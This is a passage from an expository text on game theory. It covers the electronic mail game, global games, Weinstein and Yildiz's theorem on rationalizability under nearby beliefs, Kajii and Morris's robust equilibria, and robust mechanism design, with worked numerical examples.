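The same argument extends to every number of messages, so the generals never attack. When θ is 0.4, there is an 82 percent chance that at least 20 messages arrive. In that case, each general knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about 20 levels. But this is still not common knowledge, and the equilibrium in which both attack no longer exists.

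Weinstein and Yildiz also construct the opposite case. They replace −0.4 with 1.2, so a general who knows θ is high attacks whatever the other does, and they let half of all messages get lost. A general waiting for an answer now believes there is a 2/3 probability that her last message got lost. If it did, the other general attacks, so she expects at least 0.4 − 1 + 0.67 = 0.07 from attacking. By the same kind of argument, both generals attack however many messages they receive. A general who has seen 20 messages knows just as much about θ as before, but now her only rationalizable action is to attack.

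### Global games

The generals' doubts in the electronic mail game come from an odd communication system, while the players' doubts in van Damme and Carlsson (1993), *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, come from small errors in observing the payoffs. In a global game, nature draws the payoffs from a range of possibilities and each player sees them with some noise.

Suppose θ is uniform between −1 and 2, and each general sees θ plus an independent error, uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. A general with a signal below 0 expects to lose by attacking, so she stays put. A general whose signal is 0.05 would attack if she were sure the other would too, but his signal may be below 0, in which case he will stay put. Given this risk, a general should stay put if her signal is below 0.064. The other general reasons the same way, so this limit rises to 0.116, then to about 0.16, and so on.

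Eliminating attacks from low signals upward stops at 0.5. A general whose signal is exactly at the limit thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below it, so her expected payoff from attacking is at most the expected value of θ − 1 + 0.5, which is negative if her signal is below 0.5. The same argument starting from signals above 1, where attacking is dominant, shows that generals with signals above 0.5 must attack. Only one action is therefore rationalizable at each signal other than 0.5.

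With smaller errors the limit is still 0.5. Van Damme and Carlsson show that in games with two players and two actions, vanishing noise of this kind selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. When payoffs are symmetric, as here, this is the equilibrium in which each player takes the action that is better if they think the other is equally likely to take either one. At θ = 0.4, neither general attacks, although both would be better off if both attacked.

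This looks like a principled way to choose between equilibria, since no real player observes payoffs perfectly. But Weinstein and Yildiz recall an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which the choice depends on the noise. In addition to their private signals, the generals see a public signal y. Their private signals are much more accurate, with a variance of ε², while θ has a variance of about 0.4ε around y. When ε is very small, the signal x at which they start to attack solves

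x = Φ(√π · (x − y)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If y is 0.5, the solution is again 0.5. If y is 0.4, it is about 0.71, and if y is 0.6, it is about 0.29. So generals with private signals of 0.4 stay put in the first two cases and attack in the third.

The generals learn almost nothing more about θ from the public signal y, but it helps each of them guess what the other has seen. A general who sees 0.4 when y is 0.6 suspects that her private signal is a little too low. She thinks the other general's signal is higher than hers with probability 0.64, which is enough to make attacking worthwhile if he attacks at signals above hers.

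### Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem

These examples are typical. Weinstein and Yildiz consider any game with finitely many players and actions, and any type from a finite type space. They prove that for each of the type's rationalizable actions and every number k, another type has almost the same first k levels of beliefs and has that action as its only rationalizable one.

The theorem needs a richness assumption. For every action of every player, some possible payoff function must make that action strictly better than her other actions, whatever the other players do. In the attack game, θ = 1.2 does this for attacking and θ = −0.4 for staying put.

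The idea of the proof is easiest to see without a common prior. Suppose general 1 knows that θ is 0.4 but is sure that general 2 thinks it is 1.2. She expects him to attack, so she attacks too. Next, suppose general 2 knows that θ is 0.4 and that general 1 knows it, but is sure that she thinks he believes it is 1.2. He expects her to attack, so he attacks. Each further step moves the mistake up one level, so the generals' beliefs can agree with common knowledge up to any finite level. If the mistaken belief is that θ is −0.4 instead of 1.2, the same steps make staying put the only rationalizable action.

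An action is rationalizable because it is a best response to some belief about payoffs and the others' actions. The proof replaces each of the others' actions in that belief with a type, constructed in the previous step, for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. If several actions are equally good, a slight change in beliefs about payoffs breaks the tie. Assuming a common prior does not rule out these nearby types, because Weinstein and Yildiz show that they can come from finite models with a common prior.

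If a type has only one rationalizable action, every sufficiently close type has the same one. The set of types with a unique rationalizable action is thus open, and it is also dense. An analyst who knows any finite number of levels of beliefs, however precisely, can never rule out that a complete description of beliefs would give a unique prediction. But when her model has several rationalizable actions, she cannot tell which of them that prediction would be.

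This undermines the use of small perturbations to choose among equilibria. Noisy private signals select the risk-dominant equilibrium, but other equally small departures from the model select each of the alternatives, so choosing an equilibrium this way means deciding which departures are realistic. The same problem affects every refinement (a rule that discards some equilibria as implausible). An analyst might predict that the generals will attack at θ = 0.4 because both prefer that equilibrium. But in a nearby model, staying put is the only rationalizable action, so she would have to predict the opposite. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a refinement's predictions survive all such changes only if they are true of every rationalizable strategy, and she could make those predictions without the refinement.

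### Which beliefs count as close

The theorem depends on defining two types as close if their beliefs agree, or nearly agree, up to some high level. Weinstein and Yildiz defend this definition by arguing that no analyst can observe infinitely many levels of belief, and that the players themselves have probably worked out only a few.

One can object that most of these troublesome types are very unlikely. In the version of the electronic mail game where the generals attack, θ equals 0.4 only half the time, so an analyst who was almost certain that θ was 0.4 would hardly consider this a small change to her model. Weinstein and Yildiz discuss an analyst who is unsure which model applies. Suppose she assigns probability 0.9 to common knowledge of θ = 0.4 and 0.05 to each version of the electronic mail game, with half of all messages lost. If she then learns that both generals have at least as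 much mutual knowledge as ten messages would provide, common knowledge becomes more than 99.99 percent likely, because such a long exchange was improbable under either version of the game. She can then use a refinement with some confidence.

Similarly, in the example with a public signal, θ is rarely near 0.4 when y is 0.6 and ε is small. With ε = 0.001, a θ near 0.4 would be ten standard deviations from y.

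Weinstein and Yildiz accept that a prior can support sharper predictions when there really was an earlier stage at which everyone knew the probabilities of all the signals. They address situations without such a stage, where the prior is only the analyst's device for describing beliefs. They also warn that their result does not imply that few types have several rationalizable actions, because "open and dense" is a topological notion and does not measure how often such types occur.

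Other theorists define closeness by behaviour, so that two types are close only if they act similarly in every game. Under this definition, the general with 20 messages is not close to one with common knowledge. This restores continuity, but the analyst must still find out whether the players' beliefs are close in this stronger sense.

The richness assumption is also open to question. Penta (2013) argues that it makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings, because it relaxes essentially all common knowledge assumptions about payoffs. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, for example, no value makes a particular bid strictly dominant, because all losing bids earn the same if a rival bids high enough. To satisfy richness, bidders would have to consider it possible, at some level of their beliefs, that someone might want to make a particular bid for its own sake. If they all understand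 that they care only about the item and the price, the theorem doesn't apply.

Keeping more common knowledge doesn't always help. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz find that in a repeated game, every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what she can secure alone is the unique rationalizable payoff for some nearby types. This holds even if the repeated-game structure of the payoffs stays common knowledge.

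### Robust equilibria

In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (1995; final version 1997), Kajii and Morris count a change as small if it is unlikely to matter. They start with a game in which everyone knows the payoffs. An ε-elaboration is a game of incomplete information with a common prior in which, with probability 1 − ε, the payoffs are as in the original game and every player knows her own. Otherwise, the payoffs can be anything. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if every ε-elaboration with a small enough ε has an equilibrium in which the players choose each combination of actions with nearly the same probability as in the original equilibrium.

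Even a unique equilibrium can fail this test. In Kajii and Morris's example, three players each choose heads, tails or a safe action that always gives a payoff of 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if her opponent chooses the other side of the coin, −1 if he chooses the same side, and 0 if he plays safe. Player 1's opponent is player 3, player 3's is player 2, and player 2's is player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays safe, and anyone who deviated alone would get 0 instead of 1/4.

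Now let chance draw a state 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probabilities that fall very slowly, so that states 0 and 1 together have probability ε. In state 0, player 2 simply likes tails, and in states 0 and 1, player 3 simply likes heads. Otherwise the payoffs are as before. Player 1 cannot tell states 0, 1 and 2 apart. She is at least two thirds sure that player 3 chooses heads, so she expects at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from tails, which is better than playing safe. Player 2 cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart and knows that player 1 chooses tails in the first two, so he chooses heads. Player 3 cannot tell states 2, 3 and 4 apart, and chooses tails for the same reason. This continues forever:

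| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | tails | tails | tails | heads | heads | heads | tails |
| Player 2 | tails | heads | heads | heads | tails | tails | tails |
| Player 3 | heads | heads | tails | tails | tails | heads | heads |

Nobody ever plays safe, however small ε is. Since the players strictly prefer their actions at every step, small changes in the payoffs do not affect the argument. There is therefore an open set of games with no robust equilibrium.

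As ε shrinks, the players' actions in this elaboration approach a correlated equilibrium, the counterpart of Bayes correlated equilibrium for games with known payoffs. The reason is general. In the elaboration, a player cannot gain on average by choosing heads whenever her strategy tells her to choose tails. Under the original payoffs, her calculation differs only in cases with total probability ε, so she can gain at most ε times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. This bound goes to zero as ε does.

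It follows that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust. This covers games in which repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions leaves a single outcome, and two-player zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. But robustness here concerns only average behaviour. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for each player to toss a coin. Kajii and Morris construct an elaboration of this game in which both players know exactly what to do in every state, yet the overall frequencies of their actions still look like those of coin tosses.

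### The risk-dominance condition

Kajii and Morris's other sufficient condition uses p-dominance. A combination of actions is p-dominant if each player i's action is a best response whenever she assigns probability at least p_i to the others playing their parts. If the p_i add up to less than 1, the combination is a robust equilibrium.

In the attack game with θ = 0.4, a general should stay put if she thinks the other will do so with probability at least 0.4. The two generals' thresholds add up to 0.8, which is less than 1, so staying put is robust. The thresholds for attacking add up to 1.2, so attacking does not meet this condition.

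To see why the sum matters, imagine states 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probabilities P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. In state 0, one general attacks regardless. In every later position, a general is unsure which of two neighbouring states has occurred and knows that the other attacks in the earlier one. She must attack only if she gives the earlier state a probability above 0.6, which requires P(n) to be less than two thirds of P(n − 1). For attacking to spread to every state, the probabilities must therefore satisfy

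1 = P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + … < P(0) · (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 3 · P(0),

so state 0 must have a probability above 1/3, which is hardly a small surprise. Staying put spreads much more easily. A general needs to give the earlier state a probability of only 0.4, so the probabilities can fall as slowly as one likes and P(0) can be tiny.

Kajii and Morris prove that no other arrangement of information does better. If the original payoffs apply with probability 1 − ε, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose the p-dominant actions with probability at least

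1 − ε · (1 − smallest p_i) / (1 − sum of the p_i).

For staying put, this lower bound is 1 − 3ε, so if the chance of unusual payoffs is 5 percent, the generals stay put at least 85 percent of the time in some equilibrium.

In two-player, two-action games with two pure equilibria, only the risk-dominant one meets the condition, except in the borderline case where neither is risk-dominant. Kajii and Morris therefore agree with van Damme and Carlsson, while allowing many more kinds of perturbation. The condition quickly becomes harder to meet with more players. Suppose everyone gets 3 if they all adopt one standard, 1 if they all adopt another, and 0 otherwise. The threshold for the better standard is 1/4 per player, so it is robust with three players, but with four the thresholds add up to 1 and the theorem no longer applies.

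The negative results require many states and correlated information. If the number of states is bounded, or if the players' signals are independent, every equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers her action to any other is robust. Kajii and Morris do not find independence reassuring, because it rules out interesting beliefs about beliefs. They also doubt that players who reason imperfectly would act as if the payoffs were common knowledge. In the game with heads, tails and a safe action, they expect real players to try to outguess each other in ways that depend on what each has heard.

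### Games that already have incomplete information

In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2026) apply the same test to games in which players are uncertain about payoffs from the start. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and neither player learns which has occurred. In state 1, both get 1 if they choose the same action. In state 2, both get 1 if they choose different actions. Otherwise they get nothing. Each player expects 0.5 whatever they both do, so every pair of strategies is a Bayesian equilibrium.

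None of these equilibria is robust. Suppose chance draws a number n from 0, 1, 2, …, with probabilities that fall slowly as n rises. The state is 1 if n is odd and 2 if n is even, except that when n is 0, player 1 has a dominant action A and player 2 wants to choose differently. Player 1 learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains n, and player 2 learns which of the sets {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains it.

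When n may be 0 or 1, player 2 chooses B, because 0 is slightly more likely. When n may be 1 or 2, player 1 thinks 1 is slightly more likely and wants to match player 2, so she chooses B. When n may be 2 or 3, player 2 wants to differ from player 1, so he chooses A. The same reasoning continues for higher n, so the players always coordinate correctly and get a payoff of 1, although each still thinks the two states are almost equally likely.

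In the limit, the players behave as if a mediator who knows the state told each of them what to do. A player learns nothing about the state from her own instruction, since she hears A or B equally often in both states. Morris and Ui call this a belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium, because the instructions leave a player's beliefs about the state and the others' types unchanged. They use such equilibria instead of Bayesian ones as candidates for a robust prediction. Players in a nearby game may have signals correlated in this way, which an analyst who knows only their beliefs about payoffs and about each other cannot detect.

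Their main sufficient condition uses a potential function, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player changes her action. If a game has one, the set of belief-invariant equilibria that maximise the potential's expected value is robust. In the example, the players have identical payoffs, so the payoff is a potential function. Correct coordination maximises it and is therefore robust.

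An ordinary Bayesian equilibrium can be robust in games like the attack game, where a player has more reason to take an action when others take it. Morris and Ui prove that if such a game has a potential function and only one Bayesian equilibrium maximises it, that equilibrium is robust. They apply this to a global game with finitely many signals, none of which makes any action dominant. Players choose the risk-dominant action, as in van Damme and Carlsson's model. The argument in that model starts from extreme signals, which this game lacks, but some of the nearby games contain similar cases.

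### Mechanisms that survive small changes

A designer, unlike an analyst, can change the game. *Continuous Implementation* (Oury and Tercieux, 2012) requires a mechanism to have an equilibrium that gives the desired outcome both for the types in the designer's model and for types close to them. This is still partial implementation, but it is closely connected to full implementation in rationalizable strategies, where every rationalizable message must give the desired outcome.

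Suppose a designer wants two partners to start a project if θ is 0.4 and not if θ is −0.4. Each partner says yes or no, with the payoffs of the attack game. When it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, both saying yes is an equilibrium. But saying no is also rationalizable, and the doubts in the electronic mail game are enough to make no the only rationalizable answer.

The designer can solve this by paying 0.7 to any partner who says yes alone. At θ = 0.4, that partner gets 0.1 instead of −0.6, so saying yes is better than saying no, whatever the other partner says. At θ = −0.4, saying no is always better. A partner who is more than 87.5 percent sure that θ is 0.4 now says yes, whatever she thinks about the other's beliefs. In the electronic mail game, where messages are unreliable, the project now goes ahead in 99 percent of the cases where it should. If θ is common knowledge, the designer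 never has to pay.

The Oury and Tercieux (2012) *Supplement to "Continuous Implementation"* proves that full implementation in rationalizable strategies by a finite mechanism is sufficient for continuous implementation. If a type is close enough to one in the model, every message that is rationalizable for it is also rationalizable for the model type. Any equilibrium uses only rationalizable messages, and all of these already gave the right outcome in the model.

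More surprisingly, Oury and Tercieux show, under a further assumption, that full implementation in rationalizable strategies is also necessary if the good equilibrium is strict, meaning that each type strictly prefers her message. *Continuous implementation with local payoff uncertainty* (2015) shows that the two requirements are equivalent for finite mechanisms if the designer also allows for slight errors in her model of the payoffs. The logic resembles that of Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem. If a bad message is rationalizable, small changes in beliefs and payoffs can make it the only rationalizable one, leaving no good equilibrium.

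A designer who was willing to rely on one good equilibrium therefore has reason to remove the bad ones after all. She cannot easily avoid this by assuming that players ignore implausible equilibria. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux note that a mechanism can fail after slight departures from common knowledge if it relies on refinements to achieve goals that violate Maskin's condition.

The conclusion depends on players reasoning all the way to an equilibrium. *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2021) instead assumes that people reason only a fixed number of steps from some simple starting behaviour. Continuity then follows almost automatically, because beliefs at very high levels no longer affect what anyone does.

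### When the payoff model is nearly correct

Robust implementation allows for all beliefs about payoff types but assumes that the designer knows how payoffs depend on those types. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris (2011), in *The robustness of robust implementation*, relax this assumption. They let the true payoffs differ from the model's by up to a small number η. A player may also assign probability up to η to the others' payoffs being entirely different. They require the model to be approximate common knowledge, which means that everyone is at least 1 − η sure it is nearly right, at least 1 − η sure that the others are too, and so on at every level.

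This is more demanding than Weinstein and Yildiz's notion of closeness. In the electronic mail game, the payoffs for θ = 0.4 are never approximate common knowledge. Each general always believes there is a probability of about one half that the other has seen fewer messages, and this chain of beliefs leads back to a general who knows that θ is −0.4.

Ex post equilibrium can fail even under this stronger notion. In the earlier example, where a seller must give an item to one of two bidders, suppose bidder i's value is p_i + 0.05·c_i·c_j, so the interdependent part is small. Then no useful rule has an ex post equilibrium, even though the second-price auction is efficient in dominant strategies when the interdependent part is zero.

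Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris suggest ignoring the interdependent part of the bidders' values and running a second-price auction. Bidding less than p_i or more than p_i + 0.05 is weakly dominated, so the auction can give the item to the wrong bidder only when the bidders' values are close. Suppose bidder 1 has p = 0.60 and c = 0.1, bidder 2 has p = 0.59 and c = 0.9, and each thinks the other's c is 0.5. They bid 0.6025 and 0.6125, so bidder 2 wins an item worth about 0.595 to him and 0.605 to bidder 1. The outcome depends on their beliefs and is inefficient, but the loss is 0.01 and cannot exceed 0.05.

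Their theorem extends this to environments with interdependent values that satisfy slightly stronger versions of the conditions for robust implementation, including the contraction property. If truth-telling is strictly optimal in the model, by a margin that grows with the size of the lie, the same direct mechanism gives almost the best outcome whenever the model is close enough to being common knowledge. The designer does not have to adapt the rules to the true payoffs, which she may never learn.

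The public good with three users shows how errors add up. Suppose slight mistakes in the payoff model shift each agent's best report by at most 0.01. If nobody lies by more than c, an agent's best report is now within 2γc + 0.01 of the truth, where γ is the weight on each other agent's type. The largest lie that survives repeated deletion therefore satisfies

c ≤ 2γc + 0.01, or c ≤ 0.01/(1 − 2γ).

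With γ = 0.4, no agent lies by more than 0.05 when there are small mistakes in the model. With γ = 0.49, the same mistakes allow lies of up to 0.5, even though truth-telling is still the only rationalizable report when the model is exactly right.
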